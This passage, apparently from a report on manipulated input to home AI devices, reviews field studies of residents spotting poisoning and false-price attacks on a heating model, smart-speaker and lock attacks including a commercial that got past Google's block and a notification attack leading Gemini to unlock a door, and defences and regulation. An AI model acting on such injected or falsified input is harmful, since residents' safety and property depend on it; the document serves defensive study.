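People's routines change faster than sensors do, so a detector like the one in *SHATTER*, trained on a month of someone's comings and goings, would raise false alarms if that person started working nights, broke a leg or had a baby. The detector could keep learning until it accepted the new routine, but an attacker could then poison it by feeding it manipulated data to learn from.

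## Whether people at home notice an attack

Detection software can miss an attack or raise a false alarm, so residents often have to judge for themselves. They have information that the software lacks, such as who last touched the thermostat and whether the room feels cold. *Doing cybersecurity at home* (Vasalou, Benton and colleagues, 2025) reports how well residents used such information in the Squid field study, the source of the price attack described earlier.

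### Six attacks in four weeks

Eighteen adults from the ten households took part. Most spent three weeks getting used to Squid. The researchers then returned, demonstrated a live attack, and gave a 30-minute training session on how to recognise and stop one. Over the next four weeks, each household faced six attacks, two each of three types, without knowing when to expect them. Households earned £10 in vouchers for each attack they diagnosed, on top of £120 for taking part.

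Squid gave residents several clues that an attack was under way. A log listed every temperature change and the reason for it. A gauge displayed the model's price sensitivity, with red zones for unusual values, and charts showed how the target temperature depended on the price. Residents could also feel the cold, or hear the valve's motor buzzing more often than usual. If they suspected an attack, they opened a separate "helper tool" on their phones, which asked four or five questions, gave a verdict and played a short video about the remedy.

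Two of the types were poisoning attacks, in which the researchers entered 40 false temperature adjustments to retrain the model. The adjustments appeared in the log in the simple version but not in the concealed one. The third type was the price attack.

| Attack | Households that noticed it | Correct diagnosis with the helper tool |
|---|---|---|
| Simple poisoning | All ten | 90% |
| Concealed poisoning | All ten, with one occurrence missed | 45% |
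| False price | Five, of which three noticed both occurrences | 10% |

Vasalou and colleagues count 48 correct diagnoses, but the figures by type add up to 47 at most. A later passage in their paper also gives four households, not five, for the price attack.

Many of these diagnoses were correct only in that the household knew something was wrong. The 10% in the table seems to be a share of all 20 price attacks, including those nobody noticed. If so, households explained the attack correctly only twice. They usually answered the helper tool's questions as if facing the simple poisoning attack they had seen in training, so the tool recommended resetting the model. A reset doesn't help against a price attack, because the default model responds to a false price in the same way. No household responded to the price attack by switching Squid to manual control, which was the right action.

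Resetting also erased the preferences the household had taught the model. According to McAreavey and colleagues, households reset a single heating profile an average of 6.1 times during the four weeks of attacks, up from 0.7 times in the weeks before. Eight households didn't consistently retrain Squid afterwards. One participant, Ernesto, gave up because another attack would only force him to start again. The default model set temperatures that people weren't used to, which made it harder to tell its normal behaviour from an attack.

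That confusion caused some of the eight false alarms, which came from five households. Other causes were a valve that buzzed because of a hardware fault and a room that felt cold because the central thermostat was elsewhere in the house. In every case, the helper tool helped the household correctly conclude that there had been no attack.

Eight false alarms against 48 correct diagnoses looks like a good ratio, but it depends on there having been six attacks a month. At the same rate, a household would raise about ten false alarms a year, and where real attacks are rare, almost every alarm would be false. (People who weren't looking for attacks would presumably raise fewer.)

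### Why half the households missed the false price

The price attack left none of the clues that exposed the poisoning attacks. The gauge stayed in its usual position because the model hadn't changed, and the log contained only adjustments the residents had made. One participant, Isaad, relied entirely on finding adjustments the residents hadn't made, a method that could catch only the simple poisoning attack.

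The log and the side panel showed the false price, but few participants could tell it was false. Twelve of the 18 ignored prices and looked only for odd temperatures. One participant, Ender, thought 20p could be normal, and perhaps 50p too. Sam knew only that the price shouldn't be "£1 or £100". Squid displayed the lowest, highest and average price for the day, week and month, and at least one participant, Simone, used these figures to learn what was normal. Most of the others had little reason to learn this, because the prices didn't affect their bills. Klara said she had completely forgotten about the price.

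Some participants also hadn't considered that an attacker might target the company's data rather than their own device. They trusted the provider, as they did with their ordinary bills, and expected regulation to keep energy prices correct.

Timing also made the price attack harder to notice. Its effects ended after five hours, while a poisoned model kept the room cold until someone reset the model. The researchers scheduled attacks for times when people said they were usually at home, but the price attack had to hit all ten households at once, so it couldn't be timed to suit each one. It is therefore unclear how much people missed the attack because a false price is hard to recognise, and how much because the attack was short and they were out. A price attack that lasted for weeks might have been easier to notice, although people might also have come to accept the high prices as normal.

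### When a correct explanation makes false input convincing

Some participants noticed that the target temperature was unusually low during the price attack, but then saw the high price and concluded that Squid was working properly. Vasalou and colleagues count two such participants in one part of their paper and three in another. One of these participants, Maya, reasoned that a very high price would make Squid choose about 7 °C and decided it was "the logic of the AI". Vasalou and colleagues quote this remark as an example of explaining an attack away, while McAreavey and colleagues quote it as an explanation of how Maya successfully detected one. The first reading fits her words better, since they give a reason to think that nothing was wrong.

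Residents who correctly understand how a heating model works may still miss an attack that falsifies its input. If the model sets the target temperature based on price, an accurate chart of the model will show the temperature that follows from any price, including a false one chosen by an attacker. The chart can reveal a poisoning attack, which changes the line relating price to temperature, but not an evasion attack, which changes only the price the model receives. A resident who wonders why the room is cold can see from the chart that the model set a low temperature because it received a high price, and may not ask whether that price is real.

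On another occasion, Maya used the same reasoning and correctly concluded that there was no attack. She had suspected one when she saw a target of 15 °C, but the chart showed about 15 °C for a price of 30p. If someone had tripled a true price of 10p, the chart would have looked exactly the same and she would have been just as reassured, although the default target at 10p is 19.5 °C.

Simone, the resident who at first doubted that it was an attack, went further and considered that an attacker could have changed the price itself. Knowing how the model worked helped her because she went on to question its input. She was also the participant who had been learning the usual range of prices.

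This evidence comes from a few interview remarks. Every household had the charts, so there was no comparison group to show whether people would have caught more price attacks without them. Few participants used the detailed charts much. Most relied on the log, and several misread the gauge. Three participants' ordinary use of Squid pushed the gauge into the red, which Klara took as proof of an attack.

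### People who didn't expect an attack

Most features of the Squid study made attacks easier to notice than they would be in ordinary life. Participants knew that attacks were coming, had practised on one and were paid for finding them. Fifteen of the 18 searched for attacks, and many did so daily, though five later stopped and reacted only when they felt the cold or heard the valve. All but one of the participants had a degree, and the researchers recruited nine of the ten households through their own networks. On the other hand, Squid controlled a single radiator and showed prices that nobody paid. People might watch the temperature and the price more closely if the system heated their whole house and they had to pay the bill.

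For *User experiences with simulated cyber-physical attacks on smart home IoT* (2023), Huijts, Haans and colleagues gave a set of smart devices to 31 participants in nine Dutch and seven British households. In late 2018, without warning the participants, the researchers used the devices' login details to switch lamps and sockets on and off, start the radio on a smart speaker, open and close a camera's shutter, and alter records on bathroom scales. After about three weeks, they told the participants that there had been simulated attacks, but not what they were, and then repeated the attacks.

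During the unannounced phase, many attacks went unnoticed, and participants usually blamed the rest on a glitch, the Wi-Fi, themselves or someone they lived with. A few wondered whether the researchers were responsible, but nobody concluded that a hacker was. Almost no one noticed the camera's shutter moving. One man who missed it said he would find it "really creepy" if the shutter suddenly opened. The strongest version of the attack on the lamp switched it four times and then twice, which is Morse code for "HI", but no one recognised the message.

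Of these attacks, only those on the scales involved false input to a model. The others operated a device directly. The scales identified users by comparing their weight with earlier measurements, and the researchers falsified those measurements, for example by adding one that was 8.9 kg too high. The scales then stopped recognising their main user. One woman assumed that this was normal for scales. A Dutch couple attributed the high weight to a painting that the woman had recently held while standing on the scales, to find out how much it weighed.

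*Diagnosing Unknown Attacks in Smart Homes Using Abductive Reasoning* (2024) proposes that occupants watch for behaviour nobody asked for, such as a light that switches itself on, because an anomaly detector that monitors network traffic might miss it. Huijts and colleagues tested this kind of behaviour, and their results suggest that people who see it also need a reason to suspect an attack and a way to tell an attack from a fault.

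Once they knew about the attacks, participants noticed more of them but still confused them with ordinary faults. Some decided that a device acting on its own was under attack, while one that ignored a command was merely broken. In reality, an attacker can cause either. Huijts and colleagues interpret the results using signal detection theory, which separates a person's willingness to call something an attack from their ability to tell attacks and faults apart. The theory usually measures that ability as

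$$d' = z(H) - z(F)$$

where $H$ is the share of attacks the person correctly identifies, $F$ is the share of faults they mistake for attacks, and $z$ converts each share into a position on a bell curve. As an illustration, suppose a resident identifies 20% of attacks and mistakes 5% of faults for attacks, so that $d'$ is about 0.8. If a warning raises the first figure to 60% without improving $d'$, the second rises to about 29%. The warning triples the number of attacks found, but it makes the resident suspicious of nearly six times as many faults.

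Huijts and colleagues didn't calculate $d'$ or give detection rates, and their data wouldn't support exact figures because some attacks failed when a device lost its connection and others happened when nobody was in the room. After the announcement, attacks came once or twice a day, whereas some earlier days had none, so the announcement may not account for all of the improvement.

### Alerts and assistants that explain them

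An alert could prompt residents to check for an attack, provided they understand it. Software that monitors a home network produces messages that most people wouldn't understand, such as "INDICATOR-SCAN ipEye SYN scan". In *Actionable Cybersecurity Notifications for Smart Homes*, Jüttner, Löffler and Buchmann (2025) used the language model GPT-4o to turn such messages into advice at three levels of technical difficulty, each in a short and a long version. In an online study, 130 people rated the middle level the clearest and most motivating, whatever their own technical skill. Messages for beginners scored better when they were longer.

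The study measured what people said about invented alerts, not whether they would act on real ones. Vasalou and colleagues cite 2022 work by Rodriguez and colleagues in which users tended to ignore attack notifications at first. Just over half needed more than one notification, and 11% needed at least ten.

Clear advice can also fail to address the attack. One of the sample messages tells the owner of a smart speaker to restart it, install updates and change the Wi-Fi password. These steps are sensible against an intruder on the network, but they would not stop a laser aimed through the window or a false price from the energy company's database. A household that followed them might believe it had solved the problem, much as the Squid participants did when they reset a model that was working correctly.

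A language model could instead investigate the state of the home. *SmartBench* (Zou, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on normal situations and abnormal ones, such as a humidifier running while the humidity keeps falling. Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged 66.1% of cases correctly when the problem was visible at a single moment and 57.8% when it had to follow events over time. Even when models detected a problem, they often misidentified the cause. Much stronger models have since come out, so these scores probably understate what an assistant could do now. The test cases were also partly artificial, because the researchers created the anomalies by editing recorded or generated data.

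Even a more capable model could accept Squid's false price, as Maya did, unless it checked the price against a source the attacker hadn't changed.

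## Reducing the risk through design, testing and law

Neither software nor residents can reliably recognise well-forged input, but manufacturers can make input harder to falsify or limit what a device does when its input is false. How much effort this deserves depends partly on how likely an attack is.

### How likely these attacks are

Attackers have long broken into home devices through weak passwords. In 2016, malicious software called Mirai took over hundreds of thousands of cameras, video recorders and routers by trying a short list of factory-set logins. *Security and Privacy Challenges in Standardized IoT Systems* (Mandalari and Stocker, 2026) cites large-scale tests in which many devices still relied on default or built-in passwords, accepted insecure encryption settings or failed to check which server they had connected to. Many devices that take commands over the home network also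 carried out a recorded command when someone on the network resent it.

The known cases of manipulated input are fewer and cruder. In one of the clearest cases in the home, Burger King broadcast a television commercial in April 2017 in which an actor said "OK Google" and asked about one of its burgers, and viewers' Google Home speakers answered. Google blocked the recording within hours, but Burger King then aired versions that got past the block. The speech model had transcribed the words correctly, but the speakers didn't distinguish a television's audio from a resident's voice. Other evidence comes from outside the home, such as the 80,000 attempts to fool ID.me's identity checks. The ultrasound, laser and Wi-Fi attacks described earlier were all researchers' demonstrations.

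Strangers who want money or a large number of devices probably have easier routes than manipulating a model's input. A criminal abroad can try default passwords on a million devices with little effort and gain full control of those that accept one. An attack on the input usually produces one wrong action in one home, and a burglar who could aim a laser at a smart speaker through a window could break the window instead.

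Better passwords don't stop attacks that need no break-in, such as holding a photograph up to a lock, sending a calendar invitation or walking past a motion sensor. The low number of known cases may partly reflect how hard these attacks are to recognise. Network operators could measure Mirai's traffic, but the only sign of a false temperature reading may be a cold room. In the Dutch and British field study, none of the participants who noticed strange behaviour before the researchers told them about the attacks concluded that a hacker was responsible, and people who don't suspect an attack don't report one. The low number of known cases is therefore weak evidence that individual households are safe. It is better evidence against attacks on the scale of Mirai, which somebody would probably have noticed.

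### Shielding and filters

A manufacturer can block an out-of-band signal only if the sensor doesn't need that kind of signal to work. A microphone doesn't need light, so an opaque cover that lets air through can weaken a laser attack without making the microphone much less sensitive to speech. A thermometer doesn't need radio waves, so a metal enclosure can protect its wiring, although the laboratory oven's panels and foil show that partial shielding may not be enough. A Wi-Fi motion sensor has to receive radio waves, so a manufacturer can't shield it from a panel that imitates a moving person.

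Ultrasound is harder to block because it is still sound. If a filter in front of the amplifier reduces the ultrasound to a tenth, the recovered speech falls to a hundredth, because the speech's strength depends on the square of the ultrasound's. To compensate, the attacker has to deliver ten times the original strength, which takes a hundred times the power or roughly a tenth of the distance. At the same power, the Amazon Echo that responded from 165 cm would respond from about 17 cm.

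Distortion can also arise in the microphone's membrane, and a filter in the electronics acts too late to prevent it. Xiao and colleagues link each weakness to stages of a sensor's production, from choosing the transducer to designing the circuit, packaging it and testing it. A manufacturer can fix many of these weaknesses cheaply in the next model, but a software update can't add a cover or a filter to products already in people's homes.

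### What an authenticated message proves

Message authentication protects readings on their way from the sensor to the model. The sensor and the hub share a secret key $k$. For each reading $r$, the sensor computes a short tag

$$t = \mathrm{MAC}_k(r, n)$$

where $n$ is a counter that goes up by one with every message. The hub repeats the calculation and rejects the message if the tags differ or if it has already received that value of $n$. An intruder who changes 19.5 to 25 can't compute the new tag without the key, and a replay of last Tuesday's readings contains old counter values. To stop an attacker from delaying a message, the sensor also has to include the time, and the hub has to reject readings that are too old.

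How well a tag protects outside data depends on who computes it and when. If Squid's central price database had authenticated prices as it sent them out, every household would still have received the attacker's false price, with a valid tag. If the energy supplier had instead signed each price when setting it, Squid could have rejected the altered entry, unless the attacker also had the supplier's signing key.

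A valid tag proves that the holder of a key sent the reading, not that the event took place. If someone shakes a fall-detecting wristband and lays it down, it sends a properly authenticated record of a fall. The copied Matter devices passed because they had the original's keys, which a tamper-resistant chip would have made harder to extract. Manufacturers also make mistakes in building these protections. Mandalari and Stocker give the example of a device that encrypts its traffic but accepts a certificate anyone could have made.

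### Training a small model to resist small changes

Adversarial training, which adds altered examples to the training data, helps mainly against the kinds of alteration in those examples. It may also work less well on the compact models that suit cheap devices. In *Attention-based Adversarial Robust Distillation in Radio Signal Classifications for Low-Power IoT Devices*, Zhang, Lambotharan and colleagues (2025) trained a large model and a compact one this way to recognise how a radio signal encodes its data. The table shows how often each model classified altered signals correctly.

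| Power of the alteration, compared with background noise | Large model (801,675 parameters) | Compact model (230,699 parameters) |
|---|---|---|
| One thousandth | 86.3% | 78.8% |
| One hundredth | 82.2% | 74.5% |
| One tenth | 63.1% | 50.8% |

The gap widens from 7.5 to 12.3 percentage points as the attack gets stronger. Part of the gap may exist even without an attack, because smaller models are often less accurate. To narrow it, the researchers trained the compact model to give weight to the same parts of an altered signal as the robust large model did. They report that this worked better than five existing methods against attackers with full knowledge of the model. The task isn't a household one, so the percentages don't apply to a doorbell or a fitness band.

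Most of the burden of adversarial training falls on the manufacturer. Zhang and colleagues used a three-step attack, and each step requires its own gradient calculation, so training takes several times as much computation as standard training. The finished model is no larger and uses no more of the device's battery.

Manufacturers can't rely on a small model's coarse arithmetic to protect it. Storing a model's numbers as 8-bit integers makes its output change in steps instead of smoothly. The slope between steps is zero, so a gradient attack has no direction to follow, and some earlier tests found such models harder to fool. *Breaking TinyML* avoids this problem by using a substitute model with a smooth response. The substitute agreed with the target 82% to 84% of the time, and images altered to fool the substitute reduced the target's accuracy on a standard set of small pictures from 85.3%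 to 38.0%. The best competing attack that relied on the target's confidence scores lowered it by only 19.7 percentage points.

The researchers needed 50,000 outputs from the target to train the substitute. They also needed temporary physical access, because they fed images directly into the camera's connection. Collecting the outputs takes at least 28 minutes at the camera's maximum of 30 images a second. An attacker would be conspicuous doing this on someone's doorstep, but can do it at home on a device of the same model.

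Certified robustness replaces testing with a mathematical guarantee. In one method, randomised smoothing, the device makes many copies of the input, adds different random noise to each, classifies them all and takes the most common answer. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved in 2019 that no alteration smaller than

$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can change the answer. Here $\sigma$ is the strength of the noise, $p$ is a cautious estimate of the share of noisy copies that give the most common answer, and $\Phi^{-1}$ converts that share into a position on a bell curve. The size of an alteration is the square root of the sum of its squared changes. With $\sigma = 0.25$ and $p = 0.99$, the guarantee extends to 0.58, on a scale where each pixel value runs from 0 to 1.

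A colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels contains 3,072 numbers. Changing each by 8/255, the limit in *Breaking TinyML*, gives an alteration of size $0.0314 \times \sqrt{3072} \approx 1.74$, three times what this guarantee covers. Stronger noise would extend the guarantee but also obscure the picture and reduce accuracy. A printed pattern on a shirt changes some pixels completely, so it can also easily exceed what the guarantee covers.

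The method also uses a lot of energy. The benchmark models in the survey *From Tiny Machine Learning to Tiny Deep Learning* (2025) use between 0.1 and 10 millijoules per prediction. Suppose a fall-detecting band uses 1 millijoule per prediction, makes a prediction every three seconds and has a coin cell that holds about 2,400 joules. If nothing else used power, the battery would last 83 days. With 1,000 noisy copies per prediction, it would last two hours. The band could save energy by running the full check only when it was about to call a relative. This would help against false alarms but not against an attack that hides a real fall.

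### Sensors that fail in different ways

Extra sensors protect a device best when no single attack can affect them all. Suppose a heating system has three thermometers that read 19.4, 19.6 and a false 28.0 °C. Their average is 22.3 °C, but their median, the middle value, is 19.6 °C. One false reading cannot move the median outside the range of the two correct ones, but two false readings can. The same radio wave might shift two identical thermometers, so a different type of sensor in another place adds more protection than a duplicate.

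The designer also has to choose how to combine the sensors' outputs. A lock that opens only if the camera recognises the owner and the owner's phone is nearby is harder to fool than one that checks only the face. But if each check wrongly fails 2% of the time, independently of the other, the lock keeps its owner out on nearly 4% of attempts. An attacker who wants to lock the owner out can do so by disrupting either check. An alarm may work better if either of two sensors can set it off, because an intruder then has to deceive both, although this also makes false alarms easier to cause.

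### Limiting what the device can do

A device can limit the harm from false input without detecting that the input is false. For example, Squid's developers could have set a minimum setpoint of 16 °C, whatever the price. The table shows how this minimum would affect the default model at the true price and when the attacker triples it.

| True price | Normal setpoint | Normal setpoint with floor | Setpoint under attack | Setpoint under attack with floor |
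|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4p | 21.5 °C | 21.5 °C | 21.0 °C | 21.0 °C |
| 12.5p | 19.0 °C | 19.0 °C | 13.0 °C | 16.0 °C |
| 20p | 17.0 °C | 17.0 °C | 7.5 °C | 16.0 °C |
| 35p | 13.5 °C | 16.0 °C | 7.0 °C | 16.0 °C |

At the average price of 12.5p, the floor reduces the drop from six degrees to three, and at 20p, from 9.5 degrees to one. It works equally well whether an attacker, a software fault or a typing error caused the false price.

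The disadvantage, shown in the bottom row, is that once the genuine price rises above about 25.5p, the floor overrides a household that would prefer less heat. In early 2023, the tariff rarely fell below its 35p cap, so a household with the default settings would almost always have had a setpoint 2.5 degrees higher than it wanted, while paying the highest price. The floor would also be too high for a resident who is away for a week or likes a cold bedroom. The developers could let residents lower the floor by hand while preventing price changes from lowering it. But if anyone with the app's password can lower the floor, it gives no protection against a former partner whose login still works.

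A minimum setpoint also doesn't guarantee a minimum room temperature. If a radio signal adds three degrees to the thermometer's reading, a setpoint of 16 °C leaves the room at 13 °C. The limit helps only against false data that enters before the software enforces it. For the same reason, it should be in the valve itself, where someone who controls the manufacturer's server can't simply remove it.

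Limiting how fast the setpoint can change is another common safeguard, but its benefit depends on how the limit is designed. Suppose the setpoint can move by at most half a degree every half hour, and the attacker triples a steady price of 12.5p for five hours. Without any limit, the setpoint is six degrees too low for five hours, or 30 degree-hours. With the limit, it falls gradually to 14 °C but then takes another five hours to climb back, and the total is still 25 degree-hours. If the limit applies only to reductions, the setpoint recovers at once when the true price returns, and the total is 13.75. The 16 °C floor alone gives 15, and combining it with the limit on reductions gives 11.25. These figures describe the setpoint; the room itself would cool and warm more slowly.

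The safe direction depends on the device. A heating system can usually raise the temperature quickly towards a comfortable level, while a lock should be slow to open to someone outside but always let people out. Limiting wrong codes is a simple and effective way to protect unlocking. If the smart lock that allowed unlimited spoken guesses had stopped accepting them after five errors, an attacker guessing a four-digit PIN at random would have had a 1 in 2,000 chance of opening it. The attacker could still disable the spoken code by using up the five guesses, so the owner would need a key or another way in.

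Asking for confirmation before unlocking a door works only if the owner knows what they are confirming, and the user in the notification attack on Gemini did not. A message on the owner's phone, such as "Unlock the front door?", would be safer if ordinary software wrote it and the language model couldn't change it. Even then, people who approve several such requests a day may stop reading them.

OWASP lists switching to a more cautious mode, with fewer functions or temporary human oversight, as one possible response to suspicious input. It also warns that overly aggressive responses can disrupt legitimate use. Squid could ignore a doubtful price and keep the last temperature a resident chose. An attacker might then send strange prices just to trigger this mode, so the household must be able to live with it for a while. Manual control serves a similar purpose, but no household in the Squid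 study used it against the price attack. A physical dial on the valve would let people correct the temperature without first working out what had gone wrong.

### What laws and standards require

Several laws now apply to connected home products, but the most specific provisions on manipulated input haven't taken effect.

| Rules | Start date |
|---|---|
| UK product security regime | 29 April 2024 |
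| EU Cyber Resilience Act, reporting duties | 11 September 2026 |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act, remaining duties | December 2027 |
| EU AI Act, high-risk uses listed in Annex III | 2 December 2027 |
| EU AI Act, high-risk AI in products under the laws listed in Annex I | 2 August 2028 |

The UK regime under the Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act 2022 began with three requirements. Manufacturers may not use universal default passwords, and they must tell people how to report security flaws and how long the product will receive security updates. These rules address the kind of weakness that Mirai exploited, but they don't require manufacturers to test what happens when a sensor or price feed gives false data.

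All three requirements come from a longer European standard, EN 303 645, which manufacturers can follow voluntarily. Its scope, set out in ETSI's *Cyber Security for Consumer Internet of Things*, includes door locks, smart speakers, cameras, health trackers and home automation. The standard requires secure communication and software that validates data received from users or over a network. This validation would reject a price of "abc" or £1,000, but not a believable false price of 33p.

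The Cyber Resilience Act goes further and will require manufacturers to assess the security risks of each product, design it securely and supply updates for a stated period. Its reporting duties already apply. A manufacturer must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a vulnerability, and a full notification within 72 hours, according to The Brussels Times' *EU mandates rapid disclosure of cyber vulnerabilities in digital products* (2026). If burglars used photographs to open a particular model of lock, its manufacturer might well have to report the attack. In time, at least the authorities that receive such reports could learn how common these attacks are.

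The Act doesn't prescribe a test against manipulated input. Mandalari and Stocker say it gives little detail on how to verify security in practice, and they expect most manufacturers to assess their own products. Technical standards should add more detail. ETSI released final drafts of 17 of them on 13 August 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *ETSI Proposes 17 Cybersecurity Standards to Support Cyber Resilience Act*. ETSI's *CYBER-EUSR Work Programme* (2025) includes one standard for home voice assistants and another for products with security functions, such as locks, cameras and alarms. The tests set out in the approved versions will largely determine whether locks have to withstand attacks using photographs and whether voice assistants have to withstand attacks using hidden instructions.

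Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to resist outsiders' attempts to alter their output. Where appropriate, this includes measures against inputs designed to make a model err. Article 9 requires tests to ensure that a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements, so a manufacturer would have to test its resistance to such attacks. These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which entered into force on 27 July, postponed them, partly because the supporting standards weren't ready.

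Most home devices will probably fall outside these duties. A product can count as high-risk if AI serves as a safety component and the relevant product law requires an independent assessment. The 2026 amendment narrowed what counts as a safety function. Its explanatory text excludes AI intended solely for purposes such as convenience, automation or performance optimisation, which describes a heating system like Squid quite well. But the amended definition still covers a component whose failure endangers people's health or property. This arguably includes a heating controller that could leave a frail person's home at 7 °C, but the controller would count as high-risk only if it also required an independent assessment. A fall detector sold as a medical device is more likely to qualify. Face-recognition locks that only confirm a claimed identity fall outside the Act's high-risk biometric category.

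The amendment also clarifies an exemption for existing products. A manufacturer that lawfully sells one unit of a high-risk system before the relevant start date can generally keep selling the same model without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. A device launched in early 2028 could therefore remain on sale for years.

Guidance on how to comply is still incomplete. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), an implementation timeline updated in October 2026, reports that only one of the planned harmonised standards, on quality management, had come out. Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA (2025), has published a non-binding guide that names evasion attacks and advises developers to plan countermeasures during design and training. ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence; Mitigation Strategy Report* (2024) surveys defences against evasion but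 doesn't require anyone to use them.

ETSI's baseline standard for AI security builds on a voluntary code that the UK government published in January 2025. The code asks developers to design systems that withstand adversarial attacks and unexpected input, and to test their security before release. It doesn't prescribe a set of attacks, so the value of a test depends on which ones the tester chooses. *Breaking TinyML* showed that a model can do well against several standard attacks and still fail against one that suits its hardware.
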